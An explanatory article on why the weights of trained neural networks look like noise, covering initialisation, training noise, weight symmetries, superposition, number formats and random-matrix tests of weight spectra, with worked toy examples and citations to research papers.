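# Why trained neural network weights look random, and why architectures are found by trial and error

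## Weights, architecture and four meanings of "random"

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Weights are arranged in tables called matrices. A computer first sets them at random, and a training procedure then changes them bit by bit until the function gives good answers on example data. The network's architecture is its fixed design: the operations it applies, their order and their sizes. A designer chooses the architecture before training begins.

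This arrangement raises two questions. The first is what the weights encode. Anyone who downloads an open model can print its weights, but they look like noise. In an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", a phrase many others have since used. The second question is why the architecture has its particular form. Its designers wrote every line of it, but they mostly kept it because it scored well. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is on its way, but concede that the field found its training methods "largely through trial and error". Someone could decode every weight in a model and still not know why its design beat the alternatives.

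### A network small enough to work by hand

Our example network has three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, write this as act(w·x + b), where act is the nonlinear function, x is the list of inputs, w is the neuron's weights and b is an extra adjustable number called the bias, which our example omits. The most common function is ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which keeps a positive number z and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, two layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

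Suppose the random start gives hidden neuron A the weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and hidden neuron B the weights (−0.3, 0.4, −0.2). Written as two rows, they form a 2 by 3 weight matrix. Now feed in the numbers (1, 2, 3). Multiplying by the matrix means working out one sum per row:

- A: 0.5×1 − 0.2×2 + 0.1×3 = 0.4
- B: −0.3×1 + 0.4×2 − 0.2×3 = −0.1

ReLU leaves 0.4 unchanged and turns −0.1 into 0. These results are activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. The output neuron has weights (0.5, −0.6), so the network's output is 0.5×0.4 − 0.6×0 = 0.2.

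Say the right answer was 1. A loss function turns the error into a single number to push down, here half the squared error: ½(0.2 − 1)² = 0.32. The gradient then gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A gradient step moves every weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The loss has a slope of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 with respect to the answer. The output weight attached to A multiplies an activation of 0.4, so its gradient is −0.8×0.4 = −0.32. To reach A's own weights, carry the −0.8 back through the output weight of 0.5, which gives −0.4, and multiply by each of the three inputs. B sits below zero, where ReLU is flat, so a tiny change in its weights would make no difference and its gradients are zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step does this:

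| Neuron | Weights before | Gradient | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden A | 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 | −0.4, −0.8, −1.2 | 0.54, −0.12, 0.22 |
| Hidden B | −0.3, 0.4, −0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.3, 0.4, −0.2 |
| Output | 0.5, −0.6 | −0.32, 0 | 0.532, −0.6 |

The network now outputs 0.51 for the same input, and the loss has dropped from 0.32 to 0.12. Training a language model follows the same steps, with the next word of a text as the right answer. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of such predictions in the trillions.

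### What people write and what training fills in

Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of a deep learning system: architecture, data, task and learning rule. In the toy network, the architecture is the 3–2–1 layout with ReLU in the hidden layer. The data are one input and its correct answer, the task is to lower the squared error, and the learning rule is the gradient step together with the method for setting the random starting weights. People wrote or collected all of these, and also chose two hyperparameters, the width of two hidden neurons and the learning rate of 0.1. This specification would fit in a few lines of code, and even a large model's specification is tiny compared with its weights.

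The eight weights are the part that nobody wrote, but they aren't entirely learned either. Their starting values were drawn at random from a range that people chose. After one step, A's first weight is 0.54, of which 0.5 came from the draw and 0.04 from learning, while B's three weights are unchanged since the draw. Someone looking at the finished matrix can't tell how much of each weight came from the draw and how much from learning.

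Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient along the way. They argue that learning is hard to understand because it involves many parts that interact in nonlinear ways, on data that nobody has managed to describe simply.

### The transformer

Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers call this list the hidden state, or the residual stream because each part of the network adds its result to the list instead of replacing it. The network alternates between attention blocks and feedforward blocks. An attention block moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's list by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The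 match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the second token's value flows to the first. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, multiplies the total, and the block adds the result to the stream. A feedforward block works on each token separately, much like the toy network. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) describes the gated version used in the Llama-2 models. Two matrices, called "gate" and "up", each multiply the list. The gate result goes through a nonlinear function and is then multiplied entry by entry with the up result. A "down" matrix multiplies the product, and the block adds the result to the stream. The four attention matrices and three feedforward matrices make seven per layer, so Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers, has 224 of them.

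### Singular values and singular vectors

A matrix is easier to study through what it does to its inputs than as a table of numbers. For example, the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 9) and the input (1, −1) into (3, −1). The two inputs are at right angles, and so are the two outputs. The matrix stretches any input along the first direction by a factor of 6.71 and any input along the second by a factor of 2.24.

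Every matrix allows such a description, and working it out is the singular value decomposition. The growth factors are the singular values. The matching input and output directions, scaled to length one, are the singular vectors. The decomposition also splits the matrix itself into a sum of simple pieces, one per stretch:

- strong piece: rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5)
- weak piece: rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)

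Adding them entry by entry gives back the original matrix. Few people would spot the two stretches from the entries 3, 0, 4 and 5, and a transformer matrix has thousands of stretches. The decomposition matters here because the Marchenko-Pastur law describes how the singular values of a large matrix of independent random numbers are distributed, so researchers can compare a trained matrix's singular values with that distribution.

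### Four claims in one phrase

"The weights look random" can mean that a person can't make sense of the entries, that a histogram of them resembles a bell curve, that the matrix passes statistical tests of randomness, or that the file won't compress. None of these implies that there is nothing to find in the matrix, though people confuse the four meanings and draw that conclusion.

Yudkowsky meant that the entries are unreadable. Quanta Magazine likewise writes that researchers can read out every value in a trained model, but the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares this to ordinary software that has been compiled into machine code. The code contains every instruction, but it means little until somebody works out what each stored value stands for. Voss and colleagues worked out what the neurons on both sides of a set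 of weights in an image network stood for, and found that the weights into one car-detecting neuron favoured windows above wheels.

A single entry may also have no meaning of its own. Ashkboos and colleagues multiply the matrices that take input from the residual stream by a rotation, and the matrices that write to the stream by the reverse rotation. This changes the entries throughout, but the model's output stays the same apart from rounding, so what the network has learned can't depend on the particular number in any one of those entries.

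The bell curve describes how often weights of each size occur. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) summarised the middle 80% of weight sizes in each matrix with one shape number, which is about 1.20 for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. In 12 language models, the typical feedforward matrix scored between 1.186 and 1.204. For the Pythia models among them, whose developers also released the untrained starting weights, Ding confirmed that the weights had moved far from their starting values, though their histogram had hardly changed.

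Query and key matrices fit a bell curve less well. In two OLMo models, Ding found that their typical shape number fell to between 0.76 and 0.99. Ding worked alone, using released models, but *WaterSIC* (2026) also reports that the query and key matrices in Llama-2-7B are the furthest from a bell curve, with slightly heavier tails.

Researchers disagree about how well a Gaussian fits the weights. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that they "truly follow a Gaussian distribution", while *Learning from Students* (2024) finds that Student's t, a bell-shaped curve with more extreme values, fits better. Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers leave out. The 2025 paper filters the data points before computing its statistics, and Ding drops the largest and smallest tenth. Departures from a Gaussian are easiest to see at the extremes. In one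 block of OLMo-1-7B, the largest weight is 107 times the size that 99% of the block's weights fall below.

Even a perfectly bell-shaped histogram of the weights doesn't show what the network learned, because it leaves out each weight's position. In the toy network, swapping the last two of A's trained weights to give (0.54, 0.22, −0.12) leaves the histogram unchanged, but the answer falls from 0.51 to 0.33 and the loss nearly doubles. Conversely, rotation can make a trained model's histogram look more like noise while preserving the model's behaviour. Each new entry is a mixture of many old ones with random signs, and *WaterSIC* notes that this pulls outlying weights towards a Gaussian.

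Statistical tests of the whole matrix are harder to pass because they take into account how entries relate to one another, and their results vary. *Randomness and signal propagation in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)* (2025) found that, in networks trained on Burgers' equation, a standard equation of fluid flow, the eigenvalues of the trained layers (closely related to singular values) agreed with those of a random Gaussian matrix. Hirst and Ramgoolam trained many small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Before training, a model with independent Gaussian entries described the weights well. After training, it described them poorly, but a 13-parameter Gaussian model that lets entries depend on one another did well, so the weights were still roughly Gaussian but no longer independent.

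A weight matrix can pass every such test and still contain what the network learned. Suppose the training data came from another network with randomly drawn weights. A network of the same design that learned the task perfectly could end up with the same weights. They would pass every test of randomness because their values were originally drawn at random, even though they solve the task perfectly.

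The compression claim, taken literally, is false for the usual file format. Many models store each weight in the 16-bit BF16 format: one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which fixes the rough size, and seven for the fraction, which fixes the exact value. *ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) found that the exponents compress to about a third of their size and the other bits hardly at all, so the whole file shrinks to about 67% of its original size.

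Pure Gaussian noise does the same. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LCT* that noise in this format needs 10.46 of its 16 bits, or 65%. Its exponent needs 2.55 bits, compared with 2.58 to 2.70 in the large weight groups of a trained model, Nemotron-H-8B. *NeuralZip* (2026) measured 2.69 to 3.35 exponent bits in other models, with 6.97 of the 7 fraction bits in use. The saving comes from the number format and the narrow range of sizes. This kind of compressor doesn't use the positions of the weights, so when Hershcovitch and colleagues shuffled a model's weights, which would ruin the model, the compressed size of the exponents changed by at most 0.05%.

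Many of the bits that won't compress also matter little to what the model does. Ashkboos and colleagues reduced Llama-2-70B to 4 bits per number and kept 99% of its performance on zero-shot tasks, where the model gets no worked examples. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) found that 4-bit values could not usefully be compressed further. We would expect this of noise, but equally of information that has already been compressed, such as a zip file, which barely shrinks when zipped again.

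## Why trained weights look like noise

Some of the apparent randomness in a trained weight matrix is real. Training starts from random numbers, and part of that initial randomness can last to the end. A long run can remove most of it, but the weights still look random afterwards. Training adds its own noise, much of a matrix's layout is arbitrary, and a network can store more features than it has room to keep separate. The format computers use to store numbers also makes half the bits in the file look random.

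### What remains of the starting weights

A trained weight matrix is W = W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is its random initial value and ΔW is the change from training. In a wide layer, the entries of W₀ can be far larger than those of ΔW.

If a neuron has n inputs of size about 1 and random weights, the n products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is only about √n times as large as a single product. Designers therefore draw initial weights of size about 1/√n, which keeps the sum near 1. Simon and colleagues note that without this rule the inputs to hidden neurons would vanish or explode as layers got wider. Learned changes add up instead. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so for those inputs, and for similar ones, all n changes push the sum in the same direction. Changes of size 1/n are therefore enough to move the sum by about 1.

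In a neuron with 4,096 inputs, a typical starting weight has a size of about 1/64, or 0.0156. Training can affect the neuron's behaviour as much as all these random starting weights do by changing each one by 1/4,096, or 0.00024. That would change a typical weight by less than 2% and widen the histogram of weights by about 0.01%.

How far the weights move during training depends on the hyperparameters. In lazy training, the weights and hidden activations barely change, but many tiny changes add up to a different output. In feature learning, the hidden activations change to suit the data. Simon and colleagues show both in one small network, reproducing a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues. A network with 200 hidden neurons is trained to match a target network with three. The two runs differ only in a fixed number that multiplies the output. With a multiplier of 30, the loss falls while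 the weights stay close to where they started, because a slight change in them is enough to correct the output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights have to grow a lot, and they turn to line up with the target's three neurons.

A lazy network's weights look random because they are still almost entirely the random initial weights W₀. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) found in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* that lazy networks matched the predictions for random matrices, while networks whose weights had changed more deviated from those predictions. Their best-performing networks lay between the two extremes. But lazy training can't be the general explanation, because networks in practice learn features, and designers of large models use scaling rules such as µP to ensure that they do.

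Large models also usually train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The starting draw shrinks along with the rest:

share of W₀ left = (1 − learning rate × decay)^steps

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step leaves 99.997% of the initial random draw. After 100,000 steps, about 5% is left (0.99997^100,000 ≈ e⁻³). Real runs usually lower the learning rate as they go, which slows the shrinking. If the rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, it averages 55% of the peak, and 19% of the draw is left after the same number of steps.

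Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured training time as the weight decay multiplied by the sum of all the learning rates. They found that this measure explains how much the starting weights still matter better than the number of passes through the data does. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and scaled the random starting weights up or down to see whether this affected final accuracy. With plain gradient steps at a low learning rate, accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, even though every version fitted more than 99.5% of its training data. Extending training from 300 passes to 5,000 hardly narrowed this gap. Raising the learning rate tenfold and adding strong weight decay cut it to 0.3 percentage points.

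Adam, which most language models are trained with in some form, can also remove this dependence. It averages recent gradients and divides each weight's step by the usual size of that weight's gradients. With Adam and no decay, Das and colleagues measured a range of 4.3 points. But they varied only the overall scale of the starting weights, so the small range doesn't prove that training erased the individual starting values.

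### Training adds noise of its own

If most of the initial random draw is gone and the histogram is still a bell curve, training must have produced a bell curve too. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (Ding, 2026) tracks this in a 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch, with the same design as the smallest Pythia model. It reports that the typical weight grew from 0.021 at step 250 to 0.087 at step 20,000, while the shape number, which is about 1.20 for Gaussian noise, stayed between 1.178 and 1.216 in every layer.

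This was a short run with a weak decay of 0.01, so by the formula above about 90% of each weight's random starting value remained. But that would make up only about a fifth of the final weight size, so most of the bell curve formed during training.

Ding splits the growth into two parts. The first comes from steps that point the same way as the existing weights, which Ding interprets as the learning signal. It made up 88–94% of the total early in training, counting the pull of decay. The second comes from the size of the steps, which Ding interprets as gradient noise, and it made up about 4%.

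This reading has a problem, because Adam made each step resemble the one before it even where the gradients were pure noise. Each gradient comes from a small batch of data, so it contains a random error. Adam averages successive gradients, and in this run each average kept 90% of the previous one. A run with no signal at all would therefore give a ratio of 18 to 1 between the two parts, which is close to Ding's ratio at step 250 of about 20 to 1 (93.1% to 4.7%).

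The weights also grew about as fast as noise would make them grow. When gradients are pure noise, Adam moves each weight in a random walk, and the mean squared weight grows by the square of the learning rate at each step. The peak learning rate here was 0.001, which gives 0.000001 per step. Between steps 2,500 and 5,000 the typical weight grew from 0.045 to 0.066, so its square grew by 0.0000009 per step. The model was learning all this time, so some of the growth surely came from signal. But batch noise alone could have produced weights with about this size and histogram.

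### Tracing a model back to its seed

A seed is the number that determines which random values a computer draws. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *SeedPrints* that they can match a trained model to its seed. If they are right, training does not completely erase the effect of the initial random values.

Researchers trained 12-layer language models from four different seeds, on the same data in the same order. They then fed random inputs to an untrained model and a trained one and selected the output positions that scored lowest in both. For each position, they tested whether the two models ranked the inputs in a similar order. When both models came from the same seed, the match was better than chance every time, with p-values below 0.01. When the seeds differed, no match passed that threshold. The effect is tiny, however: in a related measurement on the most biased tokens, the rank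 correlation between the starting model and its trained version was about 0.006, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The weights matched much better. Tong and colleagues also compared all the parameters of each starting model with those of its trained version, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. They got 0.58, which seems hard to reconcile with a remainder of 5%. But part of this match doesn't come from the random draw. Two models from different seeds, one of them after further training, still scored 0.30 to 0.33, probably because some parameters, such as the scale factors in normalization layers, start at the same value in every model.

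The models also saw only about 10 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. Tong and colleagues don't report the learning rate, decay or number of steps that the formula needs. They recognised descendants of Llama-2-7B after as many as 500 billion tokens of further training, but they compared those descendants with the finished model, not its random starting weights.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, explains why an untrained model has a signature. According to the paper, functions such as ReLU treat positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the activations for all inputs towards one direction that depends on the seed. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over tokens. One small untrained GPT-2-style model, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, predicted the same token for 6.75% of random inputs.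 The effect was much weaker in a Llama-2-style model, where no token was predicted for more than 0.09% of inputs. After training, Li and colleagues found only a small correlation between a model and its starting version, and the distribution of that correlation overlapped with the one for a different seed.

*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that a model's text can reveal which model wrote it even when the candidates had identical training data, and that a different random seed can be enough to make them distinguishable. That makes it more plausible that seeds have lasting effects, but it doesn't connect a finished model to its starting weights. The seed does seem to leave a trace in briefly trained models, but the trace in their outputs is much too faint to explain why the weights of a long-trained model look like noise.

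### Arbitrary coordinates

Even if training could remove all the noise, the weights would still be arranged arbitrarily. In the toy network, we can swap neurons A and B, along with their output weights, and the network computes the same function. A layer with 512 hidden neurons allows 512! orders, or about 10^1166, and each gives a different-looking matrix. The sizes of the weights are also partly arbitrary. If we double all of A's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight, the network's output doesn't change, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output.

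Comparing two networks entry by entry can therefore be misleading. The trained toy network and its swapped copy behave identically, but if we average their weights, both hidden neurons get the weights (0.12, 0.14, 0.01) and both output weights become −0.034. For the input (1, 2, 3), the averaged network outputs −0.03, while each original outputs 0.51.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) asked whether separately trained networks differ mainly in the order of their neurons. They reordered one network's neurons to match another's, then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. For some ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the loss didn't rise anywhere along the line, although it usually rises sharply without reordering. This result depended on how wide the networks were and how long they had trained. The paper also gives a counterexample in which no reordering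 removes the rise.

*REPAIR* (Jordan et al., 2022) later showed that averaging two networks shrinks the variation in their activations, even after reordering. Correcting this removed 74% of the rise in loss for ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs. So reordering explains some of the difference between trained networks, and perhaps nearly all of it in some networks, but it isn't a general explanation.

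Attention weights can be changed in far more ways than reordering without changing the output. The score between two tokens is the dot product of a query q and a key k, the sum of the products of their matching entries. If q is (1, 2) and k is (3, 1), the score is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Multiplying every query by the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) turns q into (4, 2). Multiplying every key by the inverse of A with its rows and columns exchanged turns k into (1.5, −0.5). The score is still 4×1.5 − 2×0.5 = 5.

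This works for every query and key. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys from the token lists x and y, the score is

(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)y

where ᵀ exchanges rows and columns. Only the product W_Qᵀ W_K affects the score, and A cancels out of it. Any invertible A will do, so an attention head with queries of length 128 has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers that anyone can vary without changing a single score.

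Many current models use rotary position encoding, which removes most of this freedom from the query and key matrices. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. A must give the same result whether it is applied before or after these rotations, so it can only rotate and scale each pair. That leaves two free numbers for each of the 64 pairs, or 128 in all. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom because rotary encoding doesn't affect them.

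For example, an attention head might look for tokens whose lists are similar to the current token's. The product W_Qᵀ W_K could then be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But W_Q could still be a square matrix of random numbers, as long as W_K was the inverse of W_Qᵀ. Each matrix would look like noise, and the pattern would be visible only in their product.

Some coordinates are not arbitrary in this sense. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so we can reorder or rescale hidden neurons without changing the function, but we can't rotate them into one another. That is why a single neuron in an image network can have readable weights, as in the car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. Adam also adjusts each weight separately, so rotating the residual stream before training, instead of afterwards, would generally produce a different model.

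### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If every feature had its own neuron, anyone who knew what the neurons stood for could read the weights one at a time. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. They call this superposition. Their model squeezes a list of features x into a smaller space and then tries to recover it:

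x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W compresses the input, Wᵀ expands the result again, and b is a bias. With five features and two dimensions, W has two rows and five columns, and each column is one feature's direction in a plane. Elhage and colleagues trained the model on inputs with different numbers of active features. When all the features were always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

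In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144°. If each direction has length one, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. The matrix WᵀW lists all the overlaps:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
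| 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. The first column gives the values before the bias is added. A bias of −0.31 lowers the two neighbours to zero, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The output is then 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others. Slightly longer directions would bring the 0.69 back up to 1.

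The same network fails if features 1 and 3 are both present. Each lowers the other's output by 0.81, and the bias then brings both just below zero, so ReLU sets them to zero. Both also raise the output for feature 2, which lies between them, so that output is 0.31 even though feature 2 is absent. Superposition therefore helps only when features are rarely active together.

Only the five 1s on the diagonal of the table do what the network was trained to do. The other 20 entries are nonzero because five directions can't all be at right angles in a plane. A network with five dimensions could set all of them to zero and do better. Anthropic's note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) calls such connections interference weights. They make it harder to learn how a network works from its weights, because they look like connections between features but serve no purpose. A reader can't pick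 them out by size alone, since an unwanted −0.81 is nearly as strong as a wanted 1.

Language models have enough dimensions for features to overlap much less. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. These overlaps have random signs, so if 100 other features are active, their overlaps add up to about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16, which a bias can often filter out. But a million features would form about half a trillion pairs, nearly all of which would overlap slightly. A table of the connections between features would contain a few real connections and an enormous number of small, noise-like ones.

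The raw entries are also hard to interpret. The pentagon's two rows are (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) and (0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59, −0.95), and an alert reader might spot the symmetry. Rotating the pentagon by 20° changes them to (0.94, −0.03, −0.96, −0.56, 0.62) and (0.34, 1.00, 0.28, −0.83, −0.79). The rotation hides the symmetry but leaves the overlaps, and therefore the outputs, unchanged. In a large layer, each weight is a sum of contributions from many features, and sums of many small, loosely related numbers tend towards a bell curve, whatever the individual numbers mean.

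All of this holds exactly for the toy model, but it doesn't show how much real language models rely on superposition. Much of the evidence on that comes from their activations, which researchers decompose with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

### The bits of a single weight

The last source of apparent randomness is the number format. In a BF16 weight, the exponent picks out a range between one power of two and the next, and the fraction divides that range into 128 equal steps. Neuron A's weights after training look like this:

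| Weight | Sign | Exponent | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0 | 01111110 | 0001010 |
| −0.12 | 1 | 01111011 | 1110110 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 01111100 | 1100001 |

All three exponents begin with 01111, because the weights are of similar size. The signs and fractions have nothing obvious in common.

*70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduces DFloat11, a compressed format that uses this difference. It gives common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes, and leaves the other bits unchanged. It needs about 11 bits per weight instead of 16 and restores every weight exactly.

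A bell curve explains why each exponent holds only about 2.6 bits of information. If the standard deviation is a power of two, about 30% of weights have magnitudes between half and one standard deviation, 27% between one and two, and 19% between a quarter and a half. Each range has its own exponent, and together the three cover about three quarters of the weights. An efficient code gives each of these three exponents two bits and averages just under 2.6 bits over all exponents.

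The fraction bits look random because a bell curve is smooth. It hardly changes from one narrow step to the next, so a weight is almost equally likely to land on either. The first fraction bit is still slightly uneven, at 58% zeros for the same bell curve, but the last ones are zero almost exactly half the time. Similarly, if people's heights were measured to a thousandth of a millimetre, the final digits would look random even though the heights aren't.

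Random-looking bits can be full of information. Suppose a message uses three letters in random order, with A making up half the text and B and C a quarter each. The most efficient code writes A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11. The first bit of each letter shows whether it is A, which is true half the time. The second bit, if there is one, separates B from C, which are equally common. Every bit of the coded message is therefore a fair coin toss, and someone without the code couldn't distinguish it from noise. This is true of any perfectly efficient code, because if the bits were predictable, a better code could shorten the message.

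Trained weights are far less efficient than that. The 4-bit models that Ashkboos and colleagues made work almost as well as the originals, so the randomness in the fraction bits is mostly in final digits that the model barely needs.

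## What random matrix tests find in trained weights

Rotating a weight matrix's inputs or outputs can make its entries look like noise, but it doesn't change the matrix's singular values, which together are called its spectrum. The singular values within the range that pure noise would fill are called the bulk, and those outside it are called outliers.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is at least as large as m. Fill it with independent random numbers that average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. If the matrix is large, the Marchenko-Pastur law puts its singular values between two edges:

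- lower edge: ν₋ = σ(√n − √m)
- upper edge: ν₊ = σ(√n + √m)

Between the edges, the density of singular values at ν is

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π m σ² ν)

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with σ = 1/64, the edges are 0 and 2, and the density is √(4 − ν²)/π, which has the shape of a quarter circle. A 4,096 by 1,024 matrix with the same kind of entries has edges at 0.5 and 1.5, so it has no singular values near zero. The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices, but at this size the largest singular value of a noise matrix usually falls within 0.01 of the upper edge.

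The entries must be independent and extreme values must be rare, but the entries don't have to follow a bell curve. Thamm and colleagues note that starting weights spread evenly over a range give the same spectrum as Gaussian ones.

### One learned direction in a noise matrix

Suppose training adds a single rule to the square noise matrix: when the input points in direction v, add three times direction u to the output. Both directions have length one and 4,096 entries, so a typical entry is about 1/64. The rule adds the matrix 3uvᵀ, whose entries are about 3/4,096, or 0.0007, which is 1/21 of the size of the noise. This widens the histogram by about 0.1%, too little to notice. But because the 16.8 million small changes follow a single pattern, they appear in the spectrum as one singular value of 3.33, well above the noise's upper edge of 2.

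The value is 3.33 and not 3 because the noise helps. If we feed in v, the rule produces 3u, and the noise produces a random vector of length about 1, almost at right angles to u. Together they have a length of √(3² + 1²) = 3.16. Tilting the input slightly, towards directions that the noise happens to send along u, raises this to a maximum of 3 + 1/3. For a square matrix with noise of this size, a learned direction of strength s gives

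- a singular value of s + 1/s, if s is above 1
- no outlier, if s is 1 or less

At a strength of exactly 1, the formula gives 2, which is the edge of the noise. Mathematicians call this threshold the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to separate structured directions in language models from noise.

A network can use signals that fall below this threshold. A coordinated change of 1/4,096 in every weight, which can matter as much as all the starting noise, has a strength of exactly 1. A direction with a strength of 0.8 leaves no outlier, but when the input is v, it adds 0.8 to the output along u, where the noise adds only about 0.016. A later layer that responds to the direction u would pick up the signal easily. The spectral test misses it because the test searches every direction at once.

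An outlier can also come from a single huge entry instead of a pattern across the matrix. For example, one entry of size 3 in a noise matrix produces a direction of strength 3. Shuffling the entries distinguishes the two causes, because it destroys a pattern like 3uvᵀ but can't remove a huge entry. The open-source tool WeightWatcher makes this kind of comparison. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), an ordinary layer returns to the Marchenko-Pastur range once its entries are shuffled, and large outliers that remain count as a sign of overfitting.

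### Tests on image networks

In 2022, Thamm and colleagues applied several random matrix tests to small image networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 and to AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, larger networks that others had trained on ImageNet photographs. In a 512 by 512 layer of one small network, most singular values followed a Marchenko-Pastur curve after training, and a few larger ones fell outside it. However, the researchers had adjusted the curve's edges and noise level to the trained matrix, which made a close fit easier to get.

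The spacing test needs no such adjustment. Neighbouring singular values of a random matrix keep their distance from one another. After rescaling so that the average gap is 1, the gaps s closely follow a curve called the Wigner surmise:

P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4)

Under the Wigner surmise, fewer than 1% of gaps between neighboring singular values are smaller than a tenth of the average gap. If the values were scattered independently, nearly 10% of gaps would be that small. Thamm and colleagues tested 22 layers and could not reject the Wigner surmise for any of them at the 5% significance level. They also found that the number of singular values in longer intervals varied about as little as random matrix theory predicts.

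Passing the spacing test is weak evidence that a matrix contains nothing learned, because the gaps between singular values follow the same curve for a very wide class of matrices. Networks whose weights had changed a lot during training passed as easily as networks whose weights had barely changed. The researchers also subtracted the starting weights from one network that had barely changed, and the remaining changes, all made by training, passed too.

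The entries of the singular vectors were more informative. In a random matrix with vectors of length m, these entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√m. Most vectors in the trained networks were consistent with this curve, but those with the largest singular values were not. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, measured where the deviation began in the first hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. It began at a singular value of about 2.3, and 14.3% of the vectors had larger singular values. The upper edge of a fitted Marchenko-Pastur curve was close by, at about 2.

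The singular vector test depends on the choice of coordinates, but the singular values don't. Randomly rotating a layer's inputs would give every input-side singular vector entries that follow a bell curve, whatever the layer had learned. A deviation from the bell curve is therefore evidence of structure, but the lack of one isn't evidence that the weights are noise.

Thamm and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfect copy of a network with random weights would pass all their tests. They argue that image recognition is different because the rule it requires fits into a few strong directions, but they leave open whether this is true of other tasks.

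### What happens when the bulk is removed

Researchers can test whether the random-looking part of a matrix does anything by removing it. To remove a direction, they set its singular value to zero and rebuild the matrix from the rest. Staats and colleagues removed directions one after another, starting with the weakest. In a convolutional layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, they could remove about 90% of them before accuracy on the training images fell sharply. AlexNet and VGG19 also kept their accuracy on new images until only the strongest directions remained.

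Networks that had to memorise gave a different result. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that no rule connected an image to its label, and trained the same design again. This time, accuracy on the training images collapsed after they removed only about 30% of the directions in that layer. The network had stored the memorised labels largely in directions of medium strength, even though the singular vectors there looked random in the tests.

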